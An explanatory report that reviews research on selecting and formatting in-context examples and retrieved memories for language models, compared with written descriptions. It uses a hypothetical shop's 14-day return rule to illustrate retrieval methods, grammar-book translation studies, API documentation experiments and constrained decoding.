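BM25, an older method that is still a common baseline, compares words directly by adding up a score for each word that the query and the stored text share. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long texts are scored lower. BM25 extends a scheme called TF-IDF, which in its simplest form multiplies a word's count by $\ln(N/n)$, where *N* is the number of stored texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the shop has 1,000 stored messages, of which 900 contain "return" and 10 contain "kettle". The weights are 0.11 for "return" and 4.6 for "kettle", so a match on "kettle" counts more than 40 times as much.

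Word-matching methods such as BM25 and TF-IDF can choose better examples than embedding models. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) found in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* that BM25 chose better examples than a standard embedding model on all three of their tasks. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models label software requirements, and TF-IDF selection worked best for nearly all of them. Newer embeddings may well do better, because both studies used embedding models that are now several years old, and requirements documents have a fixed vocabulary that suits word matching.

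The choice between the two methods hardly matters for the kettle, because neither checks whether a number is above or below 14. Word matching treats "20" and "12" as unrelated strings, just as it would "20" and "21". Embeddings may place all three numbers close together.

### The nearest kettle and the distant raincoat

The toaster case causes trouble because it is old, but retrieval can also go wrong when every stored case is current and correct. Suppose the shop deletes every case from when the limit was 30 days. The customer with the kettle still writes on day 20, and the search returns these scores (invented for this example).

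| Stored case | Similarity | Days since purchase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, too noisy | 0.95 | 12 | Accepted |
| Kettle, wrong colour | 0.93 | 9 | Accepted |
| Toaster, unwanted gift | 0.88 | 13 | Accepted |
| Raincoat, wrong size | 0.67 | 26 | Refused |

A system that retrieves the three most similar examples puts only acceptances in the prompt. Those decisions were correct under the 14-day limit, but accepting this customer's return would be wrong. The raincoat has little in common with the kettle except that it was also returned too late, which is all that matters under the rule.

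The raincoat is also the only one of the four examples that helps distinguish a 14-day limit from a 30-day one, because the shop would refuse a return on day 26 only under the 14-day rule. It would accept returns on days 9, 12 and 13 under either rule, so those cases have a ratio of 1 to 1 in the earlier odds calculation and shouldn't change a careful reasoner's estimate. They still mislead the model because it copies the examples it sees, and these are three fluent acceptances with no refusal.

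In general, similar wording is not a reliable sign that two cases share the feature a rule depends on. Lawyers handle this by "distinguishing" a precedent, which means arguing that it differs from the present case in a respect that matters. A search engine can do something equivalent only if somebody builds it in. The shop could store the number of days as a separate field and retrieve only cases on the same side of the limit. But it would need to know the rule to do so, and a program given the rule and the number of days can decide the return without any examples. The raincoat case would then be useful only for showing how the shop words a refusal. A filter like this is more useful when the rule needs judgement, for instance if the shop takes back only "unused" goods. Staff could tag past cases in which that word decided the outcome, and the model could still learn from them.

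### Training the search on what helps

Instead of assuming that similar examples help, Rubin and colleagues measured which ones did. Their tasks required a model to turn a request into a formal representation, such as a small program or a list of steps. For each training input *x* with correct output *y*, they used BM25 to find 50 candidate examples whose outputs resembled *y*. They then scored each candidate *e* by the probability that a language model gave to the correct output when *e* was in the prompt:

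$$s(e) = P(y \mid e, x).$$

They labelled the five best candidates as good and the five worst as bad, and trained two small encoders, one for new inputs and one for stored examples. After training, the inner product of the two embeddings should be high when the example helps. The system needs the correct output only during training, so it can later search for examples to use with a request nobody has answered yet.

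| Percentage correct (GPT-Neo) | Question steps (BREAK) | Assistant commands (MTOP) | Calendar programs (SMCalFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Embedding similarity | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Trained retriever | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |

One test question asked for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. A retriever trained on word overlap between outputs fetched "What destination has the fewest number of flights?" That question is also about flights, but answering it doesn't end with looking up a code. The retriever trained on results fetched a question about the code of the city with the most students. The topic is different, but answering it takes the same steps in the same order, with "highest" in place of "lowest". With that example, the model answered the airport question correctly.

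These models were weak by today's standards, and the retriever could have chosen better examples. When the researchers gave the scoring model the correct output and used it to select the examples directly, accuracy on BREAK rose from 31.9% to 43.1%. *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (2023) later trained a reward model on the language model's feedback to rate examples, then used it to train the retriever.

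A retriever trained this way might well find the raincoat example, since a refusal in the prompt makes another refusal more likely. But it would have to learn from the message alone that the number of days matters, and the training replies would have to be correct under the current rule. If they dated from when the limit was 30 days, the method would score acceptances as helpful, and the retriever would learn to fetch more of them.

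### Selecting for variety

Rubin and colleagues scored each example separately, although the model sees them together. Two near-identical kettle cases can both score well even though the second adds almost nothing. A common remedy, maximal marginal relevance, subtracts a penalty for resembling an example that is already in the set:

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(x,e) - (1-\lambda)\max_{c\,\in\,\text{chosen}}\text{sim}(e,c).$$

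Suppose λ is 0.5 and the noisy kettle has a similarity of 0.97 to the other kettle, 0.90 to the toaster and 0.60 to the raincoat. Once the search has chosen the noisy kettle, the other kettle scores −0.02, the toaster −0.01 and the raincoat 0.035, so the raincoat comes second. This is partly luck, because the raincoat is chosen for being a different product, and a raincoat that came back on day 5 would also have come second.

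Tang and colleagues used a simpler method that fits the shop better. They cycled through the possible labels, taking one example of each, until the prompt had enough examples. If the labels are accept and refuse, this guarantees at least one refusal. It also compensates for an unbalanced set of stored examples, where random or nearest examples may all have the most common label.

There is some evidence that including examples of every class matters more than adding more examples. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, had small open models judge whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that represented each class worked about as well as larger sets, or better. When the models saw only one example, its label affected accuracy for most of them, and examples in which the second sentence did follow worked best. Retrieving only the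 most similar example therefore also determines which label the model sees.

### Ranking cases by how easily they adapt

Well before language models, researchers in case-based reasoning had noticed that similar cases are not always useful ones. In *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval*, Smyth and Keane (1998) questioned the assumption that the most similar case is the most useful. Their system, Déjà Vu, designs control software for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. It ranks stored designs by how much work each would take to adapt to the new task. They described this method and its tests in an earlier report, *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*.

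Déjà Vu has a library of "specialists", each of which can make one kind of local change, such as turning a one-speed movement into a two-speed one. A specialist has a description of the change and a procedure for making it. During retrieval, the system reads only the descriptions:

1. It discards cases that no specialist could bring closer to the new task.
2. It matches the features of each remaining case with those of the task, drops any case that leaves part of the task uncovered, and estimates the cost of the changes.
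3. It looks for knock-on problems. A faster vehicle uses more power and might run out, and a vehicle that now carries a coil needs its platform at a different height. Ten general repair strategies deal with such problems, and each adds to the cost.

The cheapest case wins, and the system passes on the list of changes along with it.

Smyth and Keane compared adaptation-guided retrieval with a standard similarity measure on 45 new tasks. When all the stored cases came from one plant layout, the similarity measure retrieved the most adaptable case 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, that fell to 12%. The measure kept retrieving cases from the same layout as the new task because they mentioned the same objects, even though designs from other layouts were often easier to adapt. Adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time in both trials. The similarity measure's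 fall to 12% is a more useful result than this perfect score, because adaptation-guided retrieval presumably ranks cases by much the same knowledge that defines "most adaptable".

The shop's search ranks kettles higher for the same reason. To turn the raincoat reply into a reply about the kettle, the assistant has to change the product, the order number and the day count. To adapt the noisy kettle reply, it has to reverse the decision and replace the refund details with an explanation. The raincoat reply takes less work to adapt, despite its score of 0.67. The search can account for this only if it has a specialist that recognises when two purchases fall on different sides of the limit, so again somebody has to write knowledge of the rule into the search.

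### Using the old answer as a draft

Hashimoto, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs*, applied a similar idea to neural networks. Their system retrieves one example (*x′*, *y′*) and treats its output as a draft, which a second network edits into an answer for the new input *x*. Two inputs should count as similar only if a small, easy edit turns one's output into the other's. The probability of an answer is then

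$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{(x',y')} p_{\text{edit}}(y \mid x, x', y')\; p_{\text{ret}}(x', y' \mid x).$$

Training the retriever and the editor together would mean summing over every stored example for every training example, which is too slow, so the researchers trained the retriever first. They trained a network to compress each input into an embedding from which it could reconstruct the output, and the retriever picked the stored example whose embedding was nearest to that of the new input. They then trained the editor on the drafts the retriever found.

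They tested this on about 76,000 Python functions from GitHub, scoring the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text. The same network without retrieval scored 19.2. Copying the retrieved function unchanged scored 29.9, and editing it scored 34.7. Without editing, a retriever that compared only words scored 23.1, while one that learned to reconstruct the input instead of the output scored 29.8, so by this measure tying similarity to the output added almost nothing.

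Modern language models also tend to keep the structure of a retrieved answer, even though they have no separate editor. Rubin and colleagues masked names and other details in a model's outputs for assistant commands, and found that 84.5% of the masked outputs exactly matched the structure of an example in the prompt. Those outputs were correct 71.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for outputs with a new structure. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because requests with a matching example are probably easier.

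The choice of draft therefore does much to determine whether the final reply follows the constraints. An assistant that lightly edits the reply about the noisy kettle will update the order number but leave "we are happy to accept your return" in place.

### Successful memories in the wrong format

A case with a sound plan can also fail because its wording no longer works. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a language model completes tasks by issuing text commands. For each of 134 new tasks, the search returned ten runs from a store of 252 successful ones. The stored runs followed an older command specification than the one in force for the new tasks.

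Adding these memories cut the success rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 72.4% to 20.1%. The 72-billion-parameter version fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. With the memories, it failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them and solved 13 that it had failed.

The researchers' remedy, MATE, processes the memories after retrieval without calling a language model again:

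1. It removes the old instructions that the earlier agent received.
2. It extracts each action, together with what the agent observed just before and just after it.
3. It rewrites old commands using a fixed table. It changes a command only if it exactly matches an entry, and leaves all others alone.
4. It lays out the result to suit the task. Household tasks get a series of steps, and travel planning gets a list of requirements to settle before finishing.
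5. It packs the memories into a fixed token budget in the order the search returned them.

The comparisons separate the effect of these changes from the effect of a shorter prompt.

| Memories in the prompt | Average tokens | Success, 14B | Success, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full runs, unchanged | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Unchanged runs, cut to a budget | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
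| Full runs, commands rewritten | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| List of actions only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |

Shortening the memories barely helped the smaller model, while rewriting 19 of 877 lines raised its score from 20.1% to 82.1%. Without the rewriting step, MATE reached only 51.5%, still worse than having no memories. The bare list of actions did not differ significantly from MATE, so the recorded observations have no proven benefit.

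Li and colleagues also compared MATE with other ways of storing experience. Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past runs into workflows, reached 68.7% with the smaller model and 90.3% with the larger. ExpeL, which distils experience from past runs, reached 15.7% and 66.4%. Reflexion, which learns from written feedback on its failures, reached 79.9% and 91.8%, but it had up to three attempts at each task and MATE had one. MATE mostly undoes the harm that retrieved memories cause, and its lead over using no memories at all was statistically significant only for the larger model.

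Trimming a sound run can remove information the model needs. When the stored runs already used current commands and so needed less repair, the smaller model succeeded on 79.9% of tasks with full runs and 76.9% with MATE. In a travel-planning test, where a plan has to satisfy many requirements at once, the larger model passed 11.3% of the time with full runs and 6.4% with MATE.

This kind of rewriting is safe because the old and new commands do the same thing. It would not work for the shop's old toaster case. Replacing "30 days" with "14 days" in that record would show the shop accepting a return on day 21 under a 14-day limit, which is a worse example than the original. When the rule itself has changed, the system has to make the decision again from the facts.

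### Learning from cases without showing them

Pang and colleagues' system uses past tool calls only during training, so it doesn't have to pick an example for each request. They use these past cases to decide how much a model should reason before it acts. A case's hardness, *H*, is 0 if the base model gets it right. If the base model fails, another language model scores how close the attempt came, and *H* is 1 minus that score.

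Training then reduces the reward for correct answers that are too long, by an amount that depends on *H*. A correct answer's reward is multiplied by

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (1-H)\,\rho\bigr),$$

where ρ is the share by which the answer exceeds the expected length. An answer that runs 50% over keeps half its reward on a case with hardness 0, and 90% on a case with hardness 0.8. A second reward checks the tool call part by part.

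The best model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 88.43% on BFCLv2, a test of tool calling, compared with 82.58% for ordinary fine-tuning and 83.67% for standard reinforcement learning. The 88.43% may be slightly too high, because the other versions' overall scores are close to the average of two component scores, and that average would be 87.8% for this model. On ToolBench, the share of tasks completed rose from 72.7% with standard reinforcement learning to 80.7%. Average reasoning length fell by 26%, from 237 to 175 tokens.

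The two rewards seem to help only when used together. On one component of BFCLv2, standard reinforcement learning scored 87.1%, the length reward alone 85.5%, the tool reward alone 86.6%, and both rewards together 88.2%. In one example, the comparison models copied "5%" from the request into a tool call that required 0.05, while the model trained on cases converted it. A retrieved example can encourage this kind of surface copying. However, the experiments include no model that received the same cases in its prompt, so they don't show whether training on cases is better than retrieving them.

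### How many examples are enough?

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) averaged results over many selections and orders of examples. Much of the improvement came within the first eight examples, and further ones added little. With one example, performance depended heavily on which example was used, and some choices made the model perform worse than it did with none.

Tang and colleagues found that adding more examples can make models perform worse. They gave seven models up to 160 examples of software requirements, such as "functional" and "non-functional" ones. On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

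The pattern changed when the models had to choose among many categories. The small Llama and Gemma models declined sharply, the two GPT models did not decline much, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples. When the researchers relabelled the data to follow a newer industry standard, all the models peaked with fewer examples, perhaps because the new categories were closer to what they had already learned. The best number of examples depends on the model and on how much of the task it has to learn from them.

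*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found the same rise and fall in all the models it tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. Prompting with three examples matched a model tuned on 5,000 instances, but only tuning kept improving with more data. A shop with thousands of good past replies may therefore get more from training on them than from adding more of them to the prompt.

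It is less clear whether any of this holds for current reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because Tang and colleagues did not test any. The closest evidence is *From Harm to Help* (2025), which gave five open reasoning models worked solutions to related problems. On competition mathematics and hard science questions, the models did worse with these solutions than with no examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly brought their answers into the expected format.

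Stronger models also seem harder to distract. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gave models eight logic examples with correct answers but added distracting material and shuffled the premises. On the hardest problems, performance fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of normal. A strong model may therefore lose little from a few extra examples, although none of these experiments tested whether the largest reasoning models of 2026 perform worse as the number of examples grows.

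They also used problems that a good model can solve without any examples, but the shop's assistant needs examples to show it how the shop writes to customers and what the shop does on each side of the limit. The noisy kettle and the raincoat would show it both, while a third acceptance would mostly give it another reply to copy.

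## Do examples teach a format or a language better than a written description?

The noisy kettle and raincoat examples would show the assistant how the shop words its replies, but the shop could also write a style guide. Comparing the two approaches is hard for polite emails because readers disagree about what counts as polite. Translation and program code are easier to test, because researchers can compare a translation with a reference or run a program and check its output. In both fields, researchers have tested descriptions and examples separately. Examples usually do better, but part of their lead comes from experiments in which the example already contained the answer.

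### A grammar book in two parts

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so a language model can't have learned much of it in training, but it does have a 500-page grammar book. An earlier benchmark, *Machine Translation from One Book*, suggested that a model could learn to translate Kalamang with this book in its prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested which part of the book made this possible.

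They separated the book's explanations from its parallel examples, which are Kalamang sentences and phrases printed with their English translations. In one example, which means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate", the word for "fish" is *sor=at*, made up of the noun *sor* and the ending *=at*, which marks it as the object. An explanation can state the general rule for objects, while the example shows the ending in use and supplies the words for "dog" and "fish".

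The table shows chrF++ scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could process the whole book at once. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with the reference.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
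| Parallel examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Retrieved sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The parallel examples alone account for the whole gain in translating into English and about 85% of the gain in translating into Kalamang. Adding word-by-word glosses to the sentences raised the score into Kalamang to 33.7, only 0.7 below the score with the whole book. The explanations helped on their own but added almost nothing once the model had the sentences.

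Aycock and colleagues think vocabulary explains this. Across their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the words they contained. The word list's results fit this account, since it beat the explanations in both directions with about a ninth of the tokens. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a later test on invented languages such as Klingon and Interlingua, also fits. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.8 points for languages with wholly invented words, compared with 5.1 for languages that borrow from natural ones.

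The last row of the table is the closest to the shop's system. For each word of the new sentence, a search picked five example sentences that shared text with it. Translation into Kalamang scored 4.5 points higher with these sentences than with the whole book, and translation into English came within a point of the book's score. The sentences took less than 1% as many tokens as the book.

The book could lower scores for languages the model already partly knew. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani with no material, 22.2 with a whole grammar book and 19.3 with only the book's explanations. Retrieved sentences raised the score to 29.2. For Nepali, where the model was already much better, all the differences were small.

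### When does a written rule help?

Translation may be an unfair test of a grammar book because it requires the right words as well as the right grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore also asked Gemini to gloss Kalamang sentences, which means labelling each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role. Gemini's accuracy was 21.0% with only the book's explanations, 40.1% with the whole book and 45.4% with the parallel examples. It was highest, at 46.1%, with the examples and a standardised list of the language's features, such as its word order. The list also helped the model tell correct sentences from scrambled ones. A description in a suitable form can therefore add something to examples, although the gain in glossing was less than one percentage point.

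Written rules help more when the model already knows the words. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) tested whether models could judge if sentences in English, Chinese and Russian were grammatical. A large model wrote an explanation of the relevant rule, and three small models read it before reasoning step by step. This cut the gap between the small models and GPT-4-class models by 56%, to an average of 5.8 percentage points.

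Other translation studies support the Kalamang result. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) retrieved only the grammar passages relevant to each Manchu sentence, rather than a whole book, but they still helped much less than a dictionary and parallel sentences. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Hus and Anastasopoulos found only modest gains from grammar books across 16 languages. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites other work in which finding the right rule was a bottleneck and models struggled to apply complex rules.

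A stronger model can translate from a description alone, at least under controlled conditions. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) generated pairs of artificial languages that no model can have seen in training. They gave the model a formal grammar whose rules build the same sentence in both languages. In their English and Japanese illustration, one rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, and other rules pair words, such as "open" with "akemasu". Applying the rules turns "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

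GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, even though a translation counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules needed to model a human language. Changing the word order had no significant effect, so GPT-5 could evidently follow a rule about order. In many of its mistakes, it chose the wrong word from the target language, left a word untranslated or omitted one.

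This weakens the claim that models can't use grammatical descriptions, but it is compatible with the vocabulary explanation, because these formal grammars list every word the model needs along with the rules. The prompts contained no example translations, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples would have helped GPT-5 with the larger grammars.

### Code documentation that contains the answer

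Programming raises the same question, because a library's documentation usually both describes each function and shows it in use. Early systems often retrieved the descriptions. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) lists DocPrompting among the systems that retrieve relevant documentation and add it to the prompt. CodeRAG-Bench later tested retrieval on eight coding tasks, mostly with a store that held the correct solutions, to find the upper limit of what retrieval could do.

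Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, applied that idea to four less common Python libraries with 1,017 usable functions. Each function's page had a description, a list of parameters and some example code. To make a task, they took an example from the page, removed the line that called the function and asked the model to fill it in. One task gave the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the expected result [5, 7, 9]. The missing line was a call to `ivy.add`, which adds two lists element by element.

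With the five pages that BM25 ranked highest, the models' average success rate rose by between 83% and 220% in relative terms, depending on the library. The largest gain was for Polars, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 59.1% of tasks.

The researchers then deleted one part at a time from every page. The table shows the relative change in success, averaged over the four libraries.

| Model | No example code | No parameter list | No description |
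|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −58% | +3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −68% | 0% | +3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | −75% | +1% | −10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −67% | 0% | −7% |

These results don't settle the matter, because the design heavily favours examples. In the main experiments, the retrieved page still contained the example from which the researchers had made the task, so deleting the example code also deleted the answer. For the `ivy.add` task, a model with the right page only had to find the same two lists and copy the next line. Chen and colleagues state that they chose this design to explore the upper limit, so the gains of 83% to 220% show how well models can find and copy a solution.

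Part of the loss also came from the search. BM25 found pages by matching the code in the task with the code on the page, and without the examples it ranked the right page in its top five for at most a third of tasks. When the researchers supplied the right page directly, deleting the example code hurt much less. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 79–90% to 56–84%, depending on the library.

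Some models also followed the example when it disagreed slightly with the text. The researchers added a false prefix to the function's name, turning `ivy.add` into `ivy.func_add`. GPT-4o-mini's success fell by 37% when the wrong name was in the example code but by only 3% when it was in the description and parameter list. The larger Qwen model's success fell by 5% and 3% respectively. GPT-4o-mini didn't always rely more on the example, since replacing the name with a synonym lowered its success more in the text than in the code.

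### An example of a different use

Users rarely need the exact call that the documentation shows. Chen and colleagues tested this more realistic situation with 133 Ivy library functions that had more than one example. They gave the model the right documentation page, but its example produced a different result from the one the task required. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without its example | Example only |
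|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

In a reversal of the earlier result, every model did better with only the written parts of the page than with only the example, by 7 to 18 percentage points. Deleting the mismatched example from the full page helped four of the five models. The smaller Qwen model solved 16 more tasks without it, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 14 more. The last model in the table, which reasons at length before answering, solved two more tasks with the example than without it. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it could adapt the example to the task.

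In one failure, the task required `ivy.conv1d_transpose` with a step size of 2 and the setting "SAME". The page's only example used a step size of 1 and the setting "VALID". The larger Qwen model changed the step size correctly but copied "VALID". It also passed the step size by name, which the description showed was not allowed. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model got both details right. An example with only one value doesn't show whether that value is fixed or has to change with the task. This is a single case, but it supports the earlier suggestion that the shop should retrieve a refusal along with the acceptances.

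Descriptions may have worked better for Ivy than they would for other libraries because Ivy imitates functions from popular libraries that the models had already learned. Deleting the example code also hurt results less for Ivy than for the other three libraries in the main experiments. The Ivy results therefore don't show that documentation for a wholly unfamiliar library can omit examples.

### Four examples from a private library

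Zhang and colleagues used two libraries that the models had probably not seen in training: ndonnx, which builds array programs, and numba-cuda, which runs Python on graphics processors. They wrote 356 new tasks and avoided copying examples from the documentation. Most tasks required several functions together, about five on average for ndonnx and seven for numba-cuda.

They didn't have a large store of human-written examples, so they had the models write some. A model read the descriptions of a few functions and wrote a task with a solution. It then combined earlier tasks into harder ones. The system discarded any solution that had syntax errors, failed tests or looked wrong to a language model judge. In a manual check of 100 accepted examples, 99 were valid. The examples so came from the written descriptions, but the tests had removed many of the model's misunderstandings.

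One version of the system retrieved the four most similar examples for each new task. The table compares this with retrieving descriptions, providing exact descriptions of the functions the task needed, and training on the examples. Scores are pass@1, the average share of single attempts that pass all the tests.

| | Qwen 7B, ndonnx | LLaMA 8B, ndonnx | Qwen 7B, numba-cuda | LLaMA 8B, numba-cuda |
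|---|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 23.4% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 8.1% |
| Retrieved descriptions | 28.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| Exact descriptions | 52.6% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Four retrieved examples | 41.9% | 22.1% | 31.0% | 17.2% |
| Trained on the examples | 48.0% | 32.3% | 35.6% | 23.6% |

Retrieved examples improved all 16 results that the researchers report, across two models, two libraries and four measures, but training on the library improved every result more. Pang and colleagues had left open whether training on cases works better than retrieving them, and here it did, for two small models. Training also took more resources, since the researchers used 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

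Examples also clearly beat retrieved descriptions in this table, in large part because the search for descriptions found only 23% of the required functions for ndonnx and 4% for numba-cuda. Exact descriptions beat retrieved examples on ndonnx, but the examples had the higher pass@1 on numba-cuda. Providing exact descriptions also required knowing which functions each task needed, whereas the examples came from an ordinary similarity search.

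The advantage on numba-cuda also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The researchers generated *n* = 10 programs per task, counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If three of the ten programs pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. With five attempts on numba-cuda, Qwen reached 50.5% with exact descriptions and 46.8% with retrieved examples, the reverse of their order at pass@1. LLaMA showed the same reversal. The examples apparently made the models more consistent on the tasks they could solve, while the descriptions let them solve more tasks at least once. The models would show this pattern if they copied from the same four examples at every attempt, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

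The models often got a call wrong even with an accurate description of the function. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was given a description of `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)`, which takes a condition and two values, but it passed only the condition. A worked call would have shown all three in place. Details of how a function works internally didn't help either. Adding the source code to the exact descriptions lowered Qwen's pass@1 on numba-cuda from 25.0% to 5.1%, and training on the source code made both models worse than no training.

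Descriptions can also mislead a model when the task doesn't need them. When the system retrieved numba-cuda descriptions for ordinary programming problems, Qwen's pass@1 fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. LLaMA, for example, wrote code for a graphics processor when asked to check whether all the keys in a dictionary were in the same letter case. The researchers didn't test retrieved examples this way, and those might cause the same problem.

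### Valid form and correct content

Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of programs that ran without an error, whether or not the result was correct. On numba-cuda, four retrieved examples raised this share from 23% to 50% for LLaMA. The examples also raised the share of programs that passed the tests, but only to 17%, so most of the programs that ran still gave wrong results.

Structured output makes this difference easier to see. Suppose the shop's assistant has to send its decision about the kettle to a refund program in JSON:

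`{"order": 4471, "days": 20, "decision": "refuse"}`

The refund program accepts only "accept" or "refuse" as the decision. If the assistant writes "declined", the program would reject it, even though a person would understand it. If the assistant wrongly writes "accept", the form is still valid, and the shop gives a refund it should have refused.

Examples in this format make valid output more likely by showing the field names, their order and the brackets. But each example shows only the value for its own case. Three examples of accepted returns show the model the word "accept", but not whether a refusal should read "refuse", "declined" or "rejected". A written description can list both permitted values in one line, like the lists of allowed labels in Long and colleagues' tests.

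Grammar-constrained decoding enforces the form directly. A program works alongside the model and does the following before each token:

1. It reads what the model has written so far and uses a formal grammar of the format to work out which tokens could come next.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and the system picks the next token from these.

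If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p* the model's original probability, a permitted token *t* gets the new probability

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}.$$

The instructions here name the decision field but don't list its values. When the assistant reaches that field, the grammar permits only "accept" and "refuse". The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

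| Prompt | "refuse" | "accept" | Other words | "refuse" with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| With three acceptances | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| With two acceptances and the raincoat refusal | 75% | 20% | 5% | 79% |

The three acceptances raise the chance of a valid word from 40% to 80%, but they also make the wrong decision three times as likely as the right one. Constrained decoding removes the remaining invalid words and keeps that ratio, so all the output is valid but 75% of it wrongly accepts the kettle. Adding the raincoat helps with both problems. Only the decoder can guarantee the form, and only if the grammar is correct and the model has enough room to finish its output.

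The mistakes that Petty and colleagues found in GPT-5's translations divide in the same way. A decoder limited to the target language's vocabulary would have blocked invented words and words left in the source language, but not real words with the wrong meaning. Similarly, a decoder that permitted only current commands would have stopped the household agents in Li and colleagues' experiment from issuing outdated ones, but the agents would still have had to choose the right current command.

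A grammar can also include part of the shop's rule. Because the number of days comes before the decision, the grammar could allow "accept" only after a number from 0 to 14 and "refuse" only after a higher one. The assistant could no longer write 20 days and accept the return. But it could still miscount the 20 days as 12, and the grammar would then force it to accept the kettle.

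## Do worked examples help a model apply written rules?

In the tests with grammar books and API documentation, examples mostly helped by supplying a word or call the model needed. A worked example can also show how to apply a rule already in the prompt, such as the 14-day limit. Experiments on baggage fees and tax suggest that one such example makes a model apply more of the relevant rules. The model often still gets the answer wrong when the new problem is harder than the example.

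### Rules for baggage, basketball and tax

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RULEARENA*, built a benchmark from 95 real rules and 816 problems.

| Area | Source of the rules | Rules | Problems | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | American Airlines | 10 | 300 | Calculate the cost of the ticket and checked bags |
| Basketball | The NBA's agreement with its players and an extract from its constitution | 54 | 216 | Find the team and transaction that break a rule, if any do |
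| Tax | US tax forms and instructions | 31 | 300 | Calculate the tax owed or overpaid |

The baggage rules are more complex than their number suggests, because the researchers counted a whole table of fees as one rule. The rules take up to 20,000 tokens of the prompt, and the model has to work out which ones apply. Each area has three levels of difficulty, and harder problems have more bags, transactions or tax forms. The researchers wrote programs to calculate the correct baggage and tax answers. For basketball, people who knew the league's rules wrote the problems and listed the rules relevant to each.

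Six models attempted every problem step by step, once with no example and once with a solved problem of the lowest difficulty. The researchers chose this example in advance rather than retrieving one to suit each problem. They did not try more examples because the prompts were already long.

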